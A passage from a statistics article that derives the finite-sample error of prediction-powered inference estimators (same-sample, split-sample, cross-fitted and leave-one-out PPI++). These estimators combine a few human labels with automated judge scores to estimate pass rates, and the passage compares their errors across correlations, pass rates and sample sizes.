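With ρ = 0.5, R is 0.82 for 20 labels and 0.76 for 100, compared with 0.75 for the best weight. With a useless judge and 20 labels, R is 1.05, so the same-sample estimator's mean-squared error is about 5% higher than that of the plain human average. This penalty disappears as n grows, so it does not appear in the large-sample guarantee for PPI++. At any finite n, the judge helps only if its correlation with the human labels exceeds a minimum.

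Mani and colleagues credit Lavenberg and Welch (1981), who worked on computer simulation, with a variance-inflation factor for Gaussian data that gives the same minimum correlation.

An ordinary regression slope leads to a different formula with the same break-even point. For given judge scores, the variance of the fitted line's height at μF is the variance around the line times 1/n + (F̄ − μF)²/Σ(Fᵢ − F̄)². Averaging over Gaussian scores gives

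R = (1 − ρ²)(n − 2)/(n − 3).

The two versions differ most when the judge is good. With ρ = 0.9 and 20 labels, R is 0.20 with the ordinary slope and 0.29 with the known variance. If the judge is perfect (F = Y), the ordinary slope is exactly 1 in every sample. The other version divides the labelled-sample variance by the true variance, and that ratio varies around 1. Using more data for the denominator therefore makes the estimate worse in this case, because the errors in the numerator and denominator no longer cancel.

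When the data are not Gaussian, λ̂ generally depends on the sample means, so the expected value of their product no longer factors. The last term of the squared error multiplies two sample covariances by two sample means, so its expected value involves products of six measurements. Mani and colleagues call this version "far less tractable" than the cross-fitted one and give no general formula for its MSE. They also quote Tillé, who wrote in a 2020 textbook on survey sampling that nobody can accurately calculate the variance of the equivalent regression estimator.

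The calculation is still possible for any particular table of pass/fail probabilities. In the running example, twenty outputs can fall into the four cells in 1,771 ways, and adding up the squared errors, weighted by their probabilities, gives R = 0.83. The Gaussian formula gives 0.82, a good approximation here even though pass/fail labels are far from Gaussian.

### Why the reported standard error is too low

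A team that runs the same-sample estimator doesn't know its true MSE and has to estimate it. For very large N, the standard approach starts from the variance for a fixed weight and replaces the unknown quantities with sample values:

V̂(λ) = (1/n)(σ̂² − 2λĈ + λ² Var(F)),

where σ̂² is the sample variance of the human labels. Setting λ = 0 gives σ̂²/n, the usual variance estimate for the classical estimator. The same-sample estimator uses λ̂ = Ĉ/Var(F), and substituting it gives

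V̂(λ̂) = (1/n)(σ̂² − Ĉ²/Var(F)).

V̂(λ̂) can never exceed σ̂²/n, because the subtracted term is a square divided by a positive number. The two are equal only if the sample covariance is zero. This is Proposition 4.6 of Mani and colleagues. It holds for any judge, including one that scores at random, because the estimated weight minimises V̂ on these labels and could have been zero.

For Gaussian data, it is possible to compare the estimate with the truth. The expected value of Ĉ² is Cov(Y, F)² plus the sampling variance of Ĉ, so the average estimated variance, divided by Var(Y)/n, is

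1 − ρ² − (1 + ρ²)/(n − 1).

This is the formula for R with the sign of the last term reversed. Noise in the weight raises the true error and lowers the estimated error by the same amount. With 20 labels and ρ = 0.5, the true relative error is 0.82 and the average estimate is 0.68. With a useless judge, the team would on average see a 5% improvement when the estimator is actually 5% worse.

The interval of Angelopoulos and colleagues uses a slightly different estimate, based on the sample variance of Y − λ̂F. Mani and colleagues show that, for very large N, this estimate is also below the classical one as long as the variance of the judge scores in the labelled sample is less than twice their true variance. This condition always holds with 20 labels in the running example, because the sample variance of 20 pass/fail scores is at most 0.26 and twice the true variance is 0.32.

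The three samples in the earlier table show the effect. The classical standard error is 0.082 in each, and the same-sample estimator's reported standard error is lower in all three. It is lower even in the first row, where the weight of −0.10 has the wrong sign and would raise the variance by 11% if chosen in advance. The lowest reported standard error, 0.057, is far below the estimator's true root-mean-squared error of about 0.082.

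A narrower interval from the same-sample estimator is therefore no evidence that the judge helped, and Mani and colleagues found in experiments that such intervals contain the true value too rarely. Clipping the weight to between 0 and 1 does not prevent this, because the clipped weight still minimises V̂ over a range that includes zero.

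## Estimating the weight on separate labels: one split and cross-fitting

The same-sample estimator is biased, and its reported standard error is too low, because the labels that determine the weight also enter the average. An evaluator can instead estimate the weight on some of the labels and compute the average on the others. With a single split, the labels used for the weight are left out of the average, which usually reduces accuracy by more than the judge improves it. Cross-fitting repeats the calculation with the two parts swapped and averages the two results, so every label contributes to the final estimate's average.

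### The two algorithms

The split-sample estimator takes four steps:

1. Divide the n labelled outputs at random into two halves, A and B.
2. Compute the sample covariance of the human labels and judge scores on A.
3. Divide it by the variance of the judge scores over all outputs, and by 1 + (n/2)/N, which is close to 1 when N is large. This gives the weight λ̂_A.
4. Apply the PPI formula to B with this weight: take the mean human label on B and add λ̂_A times the difference between the judge's average on the unlabelled outputs and its average on B.

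The cross-fitted estimator adds two more:

5. Estimate a weight λ̂_B on B, and use it to form an estimate on A.
6. Average the two estimates.

The cross-fitted version uses every label both in the average and to estimate a weight, but it never uses an item's label to estimate the weight that multiplies that item's judge score.

Papers use "sample splitting" for both procedures. *The Last Expectation* (Friedli, Papaioannou and Straub, 2026) uses it for the version that swaps and averages. *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (Fava, 2025) applies "split-sample" to single splits, cross-fitting and repeated splits. "Cross-fitted PPI++" is also ambiguous. In their work on power analysis, Chen and colleagues use it for an estimator that trains the predictor itself fold by fold and then applies one common weight.

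The earlier sample of 20 labels shows how much depends on the split. Take the case in which the humans and the judge both passed 17 outputs and both failed two, and the judge wrongly passed one. The same-sample estimate was 0.794. With halves of ten, the result depends only on where the three unusual outputs fall:

| Where the outputs fall | Share of splits | Two weights | Two split-sample estimates | Cross-fitted estimate |
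|---|---|---|---|---|
| One joint fail in each half | 53% | 0.56, 0.62 | 0.84, 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Both joint fails in one half, together with the wrong pass | 21% | 0.97, 0 | 0.81, 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Both joint fails in one half, the wrong pass in the other | 26% | 1.11, 0 | 0.68, 0.80 | 0.74 |

The weight is zero when the judge passed all ten outputs in a half, which happens in about one in nine halves in the running example. Depending on the split, the same 20 labels can give a split-sample estimate from 0.68 to 0.84, while the cross-fitted estimate varies by only five points. Fava notes that such differences between splits can change whether a result is statistically significant. An evaluator should fix the split before looking at any results, since choosing among splits afterwards would introduce a new bias.

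### Why separate labels remove the bias

As before, take N to be so large that the mean μF and the variance Var(F) of the judge scores are known. The error of the estimate formed on B is

(Ȳ_B − θ) + λ̂_A(μF − F̄_B),

where Ȳ_B and F̄_B are the averages on B. The first part has expected value zero. In the second part, λ̂_A depends only on the outputs in A, and F̄_B only on those in B. Because these are different, independent outputs, the expected value of the product is the product of the expected values:

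E[λ̂_A] × E[μF − F̄_B] = E[λ̂_A] × 0 = 0.

The same-sample estimator does not allow this step, because its weight and its judge average can be correlated.

The estimate is unbiased for any weight that the labels in B did not influence, even if an evaluator clips the weight, shrinks it or gets its sign wrong. This holds for any distribution of the labels. Mani and colleagues prove the result for the cross-fitted estimator, which is unbiased because it averages two unbiased estimates, even though the two are not independent.

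*"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference* (van der Laan and van der Laan, 2026) places this in a wider family of estimators. Each one takes the average of a fixed function of the inputs and corrects it by the function's average error on the labelled outputs, and it is unbiased for every such function. The function can be a judge score multiplied by a weight estimated from other labels, or a curve fitted to other labels that converts judge scores into expected human labels.

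Step 3 of the algorithm uses the variance of the judge scores over all outputs, including those in B. This causes no bias, even for a finite N, because the variance is the same whichever scores belong to B and whichever to the unlabelled outputs. Under random labelling, knowing the variance therefore doesn't help predict which of the two groups has the higher average.

### The error of a single split

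Once A has determined the weight, the estimate on B is ordinary PPI with a fixed weight and n/2 labels. Its variance for a given weight λ is Var(Y − λF)/(n/2), and the numerator is the parabola from the fixed-weight case:

Var(Y − λF) = Var(Y) − Cov(Y, F)²/Var(F) + (λ − λ*)² Var(F).

The estimate has expected value θ whatever weight A produces, so its overall variance is the average of this expression over the weights A might produce. Only the last term depends on the weight. Since λ̂_A is the sample covariance divided by Var(F), its average squared distance from λ* is the sample covariance's average squared error, divided by Var(F)².

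Write Δ(m) for the expected squared error of a sample covariance computed on m labels. Then

MSE(split-sample) = (2/n) × [Var(Y) − Cov(Y, F)²/Var(F) + Δ(n/2)/Var(F)].

The terms in brackets are the variance of a human label, the reduction due to the judge, and the loss from error in estimating the covariance. The factor of 2 appears because the average uses only half the labels.

The bracket alone determines whether the judge improves on the plain average of the labels in B. Mani and colleagues show that the judge does so exactly when Δ(n/2) is less than Cov(Y, F)². In the running example with 20 labels, Δ(10) is about 0.0052 and the squared covariance is 0.0064, so the judge reduces the mean-squared error by about 5% compared with the plain average of the ten labels in B. Compared with the plain average of all 20 labels, however, the relative error R is 1.90, and the typical error grows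 from 0.089 to 0.123.

More labels don't solve this, because even with a perfectly known weight, a half-and-half split has R = 2(1 − ρ²), which is below 1 only if ρ exceeds about 0.71. In the running example, where ρ = 0.5, R never falls below 1.5. Under the conditions of Dorner and colleagues' theorem, ρ² is at most 0.5, so for the judges it covers, estimating the weight on one half of the labels and averaging over the other is always worse than ignoring the judge.

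### The error in the covariance

Both the split-sample and the cross-fitted formula depend on Δ. Mani and colleagues derive it exactly for any distribution with finite fourth moments, in their Lemma 4.1. For m labels, and with μY = θ,

Δ(m) = Cov(F², Y²)/m + Var(F)Var(Y)/(m − 1) − (m − 2)Cov(Y, F)²/(m(m − 1)) − (2/m)[μF Cov(Y², F) + μY Cov(F², Y) − 2μF μY Cov(Y, F)].

(The last line of the proof in the paper's appendix has 1/m in front of the square bracket. The lemma itself, with 2/m, is correct.)

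Every term here shrinks roughly as 1/m, which hides how much each contributes. The formula becomes simpler in terms of the deviations y = Y − θ and f = F − μF:

Δ(m) = Var(yf)/m + [Var(Y)Var(F) + Cov(Y, F)²]/(m(m − 1)).

If the evaluator knew both true means, the covariance estimate would be a plain average of the m products yf, with variance Var(yf)/m. In that case, this 1/m term would be the whole error. The term that shrinks as 1/m² is the extra error from estimating the two means from the same m labels.

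In the running example the numerators are 0.048 and 0.032:

| Labels used for the weight | 1/m term | 1/m² term | Standard deviation of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0048 | 0.0004 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.0024 | 0.0001 | 0.31 |
| 50 | 0.0010 | 0.00001 | 0.19 |

The best weight is 0.5, so a weight estimated on ten labels has a standard deviation almost as large as the weight itself.

For Gaussian data, Var(yf) equals Var(Y)Var(F) + Cov(Y, F)², and the two terms combine into [Var(Y)Var(F) + Cov(Y, F)²]/(m − 1). Var(yf) can be considerably larger for pass/fail data. In the running example it is 0.048, compared with 0.032 for Gaussian data with the same variances and covariance. Most of the difference comes from the 12% of outputs that both the judge and the humans fail. Each has a product yf of 0.64, compared with 0.04 for an output that both pass, so the estimated covariance depends heavily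 on how many of these outputs the sample contains.

### The error of the cross-fitted estimator

If the two estimates were independent, averaging them would halve the variance and exactly cancel the factor of 2. They are not independent, because each half supplies both the average in one estimate and the weight in the other. The MSE of their average is

½ × MSE(split-sample) + ½ × E[(error of the estimate on A) × (error of the estimate on B)].

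Each error has a human-label part and a judge part. Multiplying them out gives four products, and three of them have expected value zero, since each contains a deviation from one half that is independent of everything else in the product. The remaining one is

λ̂_B(μF − F̄_A) × λ̂_A(μF − F̄_B).

Here each weight multiplies the judge average of the other half. The order of multiplication doesn't matter, so the factors can be regrouped by half:

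[λ̂_A(μF − F̄_A)] × [λ̂_B(μF − F̄_B)].

The two brackets now come from separate outputs, so their expected values multiply. Each is the correction that a same-sample estimator would make on that half alone, and its expected value is the same-sample bias with n/2 labels, −2E[yf²]/(n Var(F)). Squaring this and halving it gives the last term of Theorem 4.1 of Mani and colleagues:

MSE(cross-fitted) = Var(Y)/n − Cov(Y, F)²/(n Var(F)) + Δ(n/2)/(n Var(F)) + 2(E[yf²])²/(n² Var(F)²).

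These are the classical variance, the gain from the judge, the loss from estimating the covariance, and a term that links the folds. The last term equals twice the squared bias of the same-sample estimator that uses all n labels. So although cross-fitting removes the bias, the dependence that caused it still adds to the variance.

A simplified case shows why the link always increases the error. In the running example, a half with too many judge fails tends to produce a large weight, L, and a half with too few tends to produce a small one, S. If both halves have too many fails, both estimates move up by a large weight. If both have too few, both move down by a small one. If the halves differ, the one with too many fails receives the small weight and moves up, while the other receives the large weight and moves down. When all four combinations are equally likely and the deviations are the same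 size, the average product of the two movements is proportional to

(L² + S² − 2LS)/4 = (L − S)²/4,

which is zero only if the weight doesn't depend on the number of fails. The link vanishes whenever the same-sample bias does, for example with Gaussian data.

The table gives the four terms for the running example, each divided by the classical variance:

| Term | Shrinks as | n = 20 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
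| Classical variance | 1/n | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gain from the judge | 1/n | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Loss from estimating the covariance | 1/n² | +0.20 | +0.04 |
| Link between the folds | 1/n² | +0.06 | +0.01 |
| Relative error R | | 1.01 | 0.80 |

The loss shrinks as 1/n² because Δ(n/2) shrinks as 1/n and the formula divides it by n. With enough labels, only the two 1/n terms matter, and cross-fitting reaches the same limit of 1 − ρ² as the best weight.

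With 20 labels, however, cross-fitting does slightly worse than the classical estimator despite using the judge, while the biased same-sample estimator has R = 0.83. Mani and colleagues prove that cross-fitting is worse than the classical estimator whenever Δ(n/2) exceeds the squared covariance. This condition is not necessary. In the running example, Δ(10) is below the squared covariance, but the link between the folds still makes cross-fitting worse. For Gaussian data the link is zero, so cross-fitting is worse exactly when Δ(n/2) exceeds the squared covariance.

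In an August 2025 version of the paper, n is the number of labels in one half, so the total is 2n. Substituting the total for n in its formulas would underestimate the error by about half.

### The reported standard error

Separate labels also make the error easier to estimate. On B, the weight λ̂_A is a fixed number, so the sample variance of Y − λ̂_A F is an unbiased estimate of its true variance. Dividing it by n/2 gives an unbiased estimate of the split-sample estimator's variance. Unlike a same-sample weight, a weight from A does not minimise the estimated variance on B. A poor weight will usually make the values of Y − λ̂_A F on B more spread out, which increases the standard error.

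For the cross-fitted estimator, the evaluator can average the two variance estimates and halve the result. Its expected value is the sum of the first three terms in Theorem 4.1, so it omits the dependence between the folds. In the running example with 20 labels, it is on average about 6% below the true variance, which makes the standard error about 3% too small. For Gaussian data, the variance estimate is correct on average. Even then, with few labels, an interval can contain the truth too rarely, because both the estimate and its standard error vary from sample to sample.

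### Uneven splits

Nothing forces the evaluator to split the labels in half. If m labels determine the weight and the remaining n − m enter the average, the derivation for a single split gives

MSE = [Var(Y) − Cov(Y, F)²/Var(F) + Δ(m)/Var(F)] / (n − m).

For Gaussian data, dividing by the classical variance gives

R = (n/(n − m)) × [1 − ρ² + (1 + ρ²)/(m − 1)].

A larger m makes the weight more accurate but leaves fewer labels for the average. For a judge with a correlation of 0.8, the best compromise is well below half:

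| Total labels n | Best m | R at the best m | R with equal halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 | 0.97 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 18 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 64 | 0.41 | 0.73 |

For large n, the best m is close to the square root of n(1 + ρ²)/(1 − ρ²). It grows much more slowly than n because a rough estimate of the weight is enough. A single split can therefore approach the limit of 1 − ρ², here 0.36, if the evaluator uses a shrinking share of the labels to estimate the weight as n grows, whereas equal halves can never do better than 0.72.

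With 20 labels, the best single split improves on the plain average by 3%, even with this unusually good judge. Cross-fitting the same labels in two halves gives R = 0.54. For a weaker judge, an uneven split may not help at all. In the running example, whose labels are not Gaussian, the best split of 20 labels uses six for the weight and has R = 1.58, and no single split beats the plain average with fewer than about 125 labels. The evaluator also needs to know the correlation to choose the best m, but cannot estimate it from the labels in B without making the split depend on them.

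A single split mainly makes sense when the labels used for the weight could not have been used in the average anyway. For example, a team may have earlier labels from a version of the system with a different pass rate. The team can estimate a useful weight from those labels if the judge's scores track human labels similarly for both versions. Otherwise, the weight will be worse, but the estimate will still be unbiased.

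### More than two folds

With two folds, each weight comes from only half the labels. Using more folds increases that share. The evaluator divides the labels into K folds, estimates the weight for each fold on all the other folds, uses it to compute an estimate on that fold, and averages the K estimates. Fava recommends more folds for the same reason in the related problem of training and testing a predictive model on the same data. With three folds, each model trains on two thirds of the data, and every observation is still used once for testing. With five folds and 20 labels, each PPI++ weight would come from 16 labels, compared with 10 under two folds.

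Taken to its limit, this becomes leave-one-out cross-fitting, with as many folds as labels. For each labelled output i, the evaluator estimates a weight λ̂₋ᵢ on the other n − 1 labels and computes an adjusted label,

Yᵢ + λ̂₋ᵢ(μF − Fᵢ).

The estimate is the average of the n adjusted labels. Like the two-fold version it is unbiased, since no output affects its own weight.

This method comes from the literature on control variates, whose early theory mostly assumed jointly normal data. Nelson's *Control Variate Remedies* (1990) gave the first systematic evaluation of the solutions proposed for cases where that assumption fails, using mathematical analysis and experiments, and covered their behaviour in small samples. The solutions included splitting and jackknifing, which recomputes the estimate with one observation left out at a time and combines the results to cancel most of the bias. Verma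 and Hanawal's *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Control Variates* (2021) applies Nelson's form of splitting, in which each observation gets a coefficient estimated without it, to algorithms that repeatedly choose among options with unknown average rewards. These algorithms need a confidence interval for each option, and using one coefficient for all observations would make the adjusted rewards correlated.

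Avramidis and Wilson (1993), in *A splitting scheme for control variates*, proposed a scheme that gives unbiased estimates of the mean and of the variance of that mean estimate. Its confidence interval has the correct coverage in the limit of large samples. Friedli and colleagues use the two-half version in engineering to estimate how much a planned measurement would improve a decision, and they credit Avramidis and Wilson with the approach behind it.

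Theorem 4.1 covers only two folds. Its proof regroups the factors so that everything from A is in one bracket and everything from B is in the other. With three or more folds, any two weights are estimated from some of the same labels, so the brackets are no longer independent.

Leave-one-out cannot have a larger error than two folds, as long as every weight has the same denominator, Var(F). A sample covariance is an average over pairs of outputs, with each pair contributing (Yᵢ − Yⱼ)(Fᵢ − Fⱼ)/2. Multiplying it by the judge score of an output outside the sample gives an average over triples, in which two outputs help to set the weight and the third receives the correction. One split into halves uses only some of the possible triples, but averaging over all such splits uses every triple equally often, as leave-one-out does. The leave-one-out estimate therefore equals the average of the two-fold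 estimates over every possible split. This averaging removes the noise from the random division without changing the expected value, so it cannot increase the variance.

In the sample of 20 labels at the start of this section, two-fold cross-fitting gave 0.79, 0.75 or 0.74, depending on the random split. The average of these values, weighted by how often each occurs, is 0.769. Leave-one-out gives the same number without a random split.

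The sum over triples also yields the variance for any n. The leave-one-out MSE is

Var(Y)(1 − ρ²)/n + [Var(yf)/Var(F) + (E[yf²])²/Var(F)²]/(n(n − 1)) + 2Var(Y)(1 + 2ρ²)/(n(n − 1)(n − 2)).

The last term shrinks as 1/n³ and is usually negligible. The middle term contains the same two sources of error as the two-fold formula, the noise in the covariance and the link between the folds, but divides them by n(n − 1) instead of n²/2. Leave-one-out therefore roughly halves the error added by estimating the weight. In the running example, it lowers R from 1.01 to 0.89 with 20 labels, and from 0.80 to 0.77 with 100. Computing one covariance per label takes almost no time, so an evaluator who wants an unbiased estimate has little reason to use only two folds.

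*A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (2026) reports a similar pattern for cross-validation, which estimates how well a trained model predicts new data. Under conventional learning conditions, leave-one-out generally has the lowest variance of all K-fold schemes, although many statisticians have regarded it as the high-variance choice. Repeating K-fold cross-validation with new random splits does not converge to the leave-one-out result, however, because models trained on less data predict differently on average. For the PPI++ weight, repeated splits do converge to the leave-one-out result, because the sample covariance has the same expected value for any number of labels.

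To estimate the standard error, the evaluator can divide the sample variance of the adjusted labels by n and take the square root. The result is approximate because any two adjusted labels depend on overlapping sets of outputs and are slightly correlated. In the running example with 20 labels, this method underestimates the variance by about 4% on average.

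## How the error depends on the number of labels and the correlation

With 20 labels, the judge in the running example lowers the mean-squared error by 17% under the same-sample estimator and raises it by about 1% under two-fold cross-fitting. For Gaussian data and very large N, the relative error R depends only on the estimator, the number of labels and the correlation between judge scores and human labels. For pass/fail data, it also depends on the pass rates, sometimes more than on the correlation.

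### The correlation a judge needs

Setting R = 1 in each estimator's formula gives the lowest correlation at which the judge improves on the plain human average. For Gaussian data and very large N, the results are:

| Estimator | Minimum correlation | n = 20 | n = 50 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sample | 1/√(n − 2) | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Leave-one-out | 1/√(n − 4) | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
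| Two-fold cross-fitted | 1/√(n/2 − 2) | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Split-sample, equal halves | √((n + 2)/(2(n − 4))) | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.73 |

Mani and colleagues prove the same-sample and two-fold conditions in their Corollary 4.1. The other two conditions follow from the variances in the previous section. A negative correlation of the same size works equally well, because the weight can be negative.

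With the same-sample estimator, the judge starts to help when its true correlation with the human labels is about as large as the correlation that chance alone typically produces. If judge scores and human labels are unrelated, their correlation in a sample of n outputs still varies around zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1). For 20 labels this is 0.23, almost the same as the same-sample minimum of 0.24. Two-fold cross-fitting estimates each weight on half the labels, so its minimum equals the same-sample minimum for half as many labels.

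An evaluator with a rough estimate of the correlation can calculate how many labels each estimator needs to beat the human average. The same-sample estimator needs more than 2 + 1/ρ² labels, and two-fold cross-fitting needs more than 4 + 2/ρ². At a correlation of 0.3, the same-sample estimator needs at least 14 labels, and two-fold cross-fitting needs at least 28 if the folds are equal in size. At a correlation of 0.1, they need more than 102 and more than 204 labels, respectively.

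The minimum correlation for the split-sample estimator hardly falls as the number of labels grows, because it can never go below 0.707, the minimum for equal halves when the weight is known. With ten labels the minimum is exactly 1, so even a perfect judge would not help.

### The relative error for Gaussian data

The size of the gain or loss follows from the same formulas. The last row gives the limit of 1 − ρ², which an evaluator who knew the best weight would reach with any number of labels:

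| Labels | Estimator | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Same-sample | 1.05 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| 20 | Two-fold cross-fitted | 1.11 | 1.03 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| 20 | Split-sample | 2.22 | 2.06 | 1.78 | 1.08 |
| 50 | Same-sample | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| 50 | Two-fold cross-fitted | 1.04 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| 50 | Split-sample | 2.08 | 1.91 | 1.60 | 0.86 |
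| 100 | Same-sample | 1.01 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| 100 | Two-fold cross-fitted | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| 100 | Split-sample | 2.04 | 1.86 | 1.55 | 0.79 |
| Any | Best weight known | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.36 |

The leave-one-out estimator's error stays within 0.02 of the same-sample estimator's throughout, so for Gaussian data an unbiased estimate adds almost no error. The difference between same-sample and two-fold estimation matters mainly at 20 labels, where, with a correlation of 0.3, whether the judge helps at all depends on which of the two is used.

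For the same-sample estimator, estimating the weight increases the mean-squared error by (1 + ρ²)/(n − 1) of its value without a judge, so the increase is larger for a good judge than for a poor one. With a correlation of 0.8 and 20 labels, two-fold cross-fitting reduces the error by 46%, compared with 64% for the best weight. The 20 labels still give the same error as 37 labels without a judge, compared with 45 for the same-sample estimator and 56 for the best weight.

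### A useless judge

When judge scores and human labels are independent, the two-fold result no longer requires Gaussian data. The expected squared error of the covariance then depends only on the two variances, and the link between the folds disappears. Mani and colleagues show in Proposition 4.4 that, for any distribution with finite variances,

R = 1 + 2/(n − 2) = n/(n − 2).

Dividing n by this R gives n − 2, so using a useless judge is equivalent to losing exactly two labels, whether the evaluator has 20 or 2,000. For Gaussian data, the loss is one label with the same-sample estimator and slightly more than one with leave-one-out. Plain PPI does far worse because its weight stays at 1. If a useless judge's scores vary as much as the human labels, the mean-squared error doubles, which is equivalent to losing half the labels.

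Losing one or two labels is worthwhile if there is a fair chance that the judge is good. For Gaussian data, R falls as the correlation rises, so a useless judge is the worst case. With pass/fail labels, however, an informative judge can increase the error much more than a useless one.

### A limited supply of judge scores

These figures assume that N is practically infinite. For the same-sample estimator with Gaussian data and N unlabelled outputs, Proposition 4.2 of Mani and colleagues gives the condition for improvement as

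|ρ| > 1/√(n − 2 − 8(n − 1)/(N − 1)).

With 20 labels and 200 unlabelled outputs, the minimum correlation rises only from 0.236 to 0.241, and with 20 unlabelled outputs it rises to 0.32. A small N has little effect on the minimum because it shrinks the gain from the judge and the loss from a noisy weight by the same factor, 1/(1 + n/N). The term with the 8 comes from the error in estimating the variance of the judge scores on only N outputs.

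The size of the improvement depends more strongly on N. With 20 labels and a correlation of 0.5, the formula in the proof gives R = 0.94 for 20 unlabelled outputs, 0.84 for 200, and 0.82 as N tends to infinity.

### Pass/fail labels and high pass rates

The running example has a correlation of 0.5, well above the Gaussian minimum of 0.35 for two-fold cross-fitting with 20 labels. By the Gaussian formula, R should be 0.89, but the exact value from Theorem 4.1 is 1.01. The errors of all the estimators in the running example are:

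| Estimator | n = 20 | n = 50 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sample | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Two-fold cross-fitted | 1.01 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Split-sample | 1.90 | 1.65 | 1.58 |

The same-sample figures include the squared bias. They are close to the Gaussian values, but two-fold cross-fitting needs 22 labels to beat the human average, compared with 14 under the Gaussian rule.

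The two-fold error is higher in the running example than for Gaussian data, partly because the product yf of the two deviations varies more, which makes the covariance harder to estimate. The variance of yf, divided by the product of the variances of y and f, is 1.88 in the running example and 1.25 for Gaussian data with a correlation of 0.5. The error is also higher because the link between the folds is no longer zero.

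Both effects grow quickly as the pass rate moves away from one half. In the next table, the human and judge labels have the same pass rate and a correlation of 0.5. The last three columns give R for two-fold cross-fitting.

| Pass rate | Relative variance of yf | Labels needed to break even | n = 20 | n = 50 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 10 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 80% (running example) | 1.88 | 22 | 1.01 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
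| 90% | 4.3 | 50 | 1.37 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 95% | 9.3 | 110 | 2.12 | 1.29 | 1.02 |

At a pass rate of 50%, the Gaussian rule is slightly too conservative. Every product yf has the same size, 0.25, and only its sign varies, so a few labels give a good estimate of the covariance. At 95%, the rule is far too optimistic. The human and the judge both fail only 2.6% of outputs, but each of these contributes 0.90 to the covariance, against 0.0025 for an output that both pass. A sample of 20 contains no output that both fail 59% of the time, and a sample that contains one or two greatly overestimates the covariance.

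The same-sample estimator also has this problem. At a pass rate of 95% with 20 labels, its R is 1.42. Suppose that the human and the judge agree on all 20 labelled outputs, passing 17 and failing three. The weight is the sample covariance, 0.134, divided by the true variance of the judge's scores, 0.0475, which gives 2.8. The human average is 0.85, and the judge's average on the labelled outputs is 0.10 below its true mean, so the estimated pass rate is 113%. Dividing by the variance of the judge's scores on the labelled outputs, as ordinary regression does, would give a weight of 1 and an estimate of 95%. For pass/fail scores, this regression weight always lies between −1 and 1.

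This matters for evaluating strong systems, which rarely fail. The same calculation applies when passes are rare, as in a search for harmful outputs, because swapping the labels 0 and 1 leaves every error unchanged.

### Choosing a method before seeing the labels

The exact error can be computed, so an evaluator can compare methods before collecting any labels. For a pass/fail judge, R for plain PPI and for two-fold cross-fitting depends on n and the three quantities that define the running example: the judge's pass rate and the shares of its passes and of its fails that are correct. Mani and colleagues map combinations of these values, colouring each by whichever of the two methods or the plain human average has the lowest variance. The evaluator marks the region of plausible values on the map to see which method is best there. In their illustration, cross-fitted PPI++ has the lowest variance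 throughout the region with 50 labels, but no method does with 20.

Three points on such a map show how the choice can change. Each judge below passes 80% of outputs, which is also the true pass rate. The last column uses a weight of 0.5, set in advance.

| Passes that are good | Fails that are bad | ρ | Plain PPI | Two-fold, n = 20 | Two-fold, n = 50 | Two-fold, n = 100 | Weight fixed at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
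| 85% | 40% | 0.25 | 1.50 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 60% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 95% | 80% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

With 20 labels, the best choice is to ignore the weakest judge and to use plain PPI with the strongest. The strongest judge's best weight is 0.75, and plain PPI's weight of 1 is close enough that estimating a better one doesn't reduce the error until there are about 110 labels. For the middle judge, the three methods have nearly the same error with 20 labels, and cross-fitting has clearly the lowest with 50.

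An evaluator who can place the judge on the map can also fix the weight directly. A weight of 0.5 does not increase the error for any of these three judges, and at 20 labels it does at least as well as every method in the table. But a fixed weight does not adapt to the judge. If the judge had no correlation at all, a weight of 0.5 would raise the mean-squared error by 25% when the two variances are equal.

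Identifying the judge from only 20 labels will often give the wrong answer. On average, the weakest of the three judges disagrees with the human labels on 4.8 of 20 outputs, the middle one on 3.2 and the strongest on 1.6. For the middle judge, the number of disagreements has a standard deviation of 1.6, the same as the gap between its average and either neighbour's.

Using the labels to pick the method is another way of estimating the weight. The rule chooses between 0, 1 and the PPI++ weight based on a noisy measure of the judge's quality, so it goes wrong in samples where that measure is misleading. Suppose the data are Gaussian and an evaluator with 20 labels uses the judge only if the sample correlation is above 0.35 or below −0.35. A useless judge would pass this test about one time in eight, and in those samples the estimated weight would be unusually far from its true value of zero.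 The test would also reject many judges that are worth using. Mani and colleagues therefore do not present their method as a way to find the best estimator without assumptions. The assumptions have to come from elsewhere, such as human labels from an earlier evaluation of a similar task.

### Planning how many labels to collect

Evaluators often plan a study to detect a gap of a given size, δ, between the true average and a target value. For a two-sided test at the 5% level to detect this gap 80% of the time, the estimator's variance must be at most (δ/2.80)². The plain average of the human labels therefore requires 7.85 × Var(Y)/δ² labels. In their work on power analysis, Chen and colleagues substitute the variance of PPI with the best weight into this condition and solve for n. When N is very large, PPI requires 1 − ρ² times as many labels as the plain average.

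All their closed-form formulas use the best weight as if the evaluator knew it. This applies to the formulas for a single average, for two groups, for paired comparisons, for relative risks and odds ratios, and for regression coefficients. None of them includes the cost of estimating the weight. For a single average, the finite-sample formulas for R can supply it. With Gaussian data and a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, the plain average needs 197 labels, and the counts with a judge are:

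| ρ | Best weight known | Same-sample | Two-fold cross-fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 148 | 149 | 152 |
| 0.7 | 101 | 103 | 106 |
| 0.9 | 38 | 46 | 52 |

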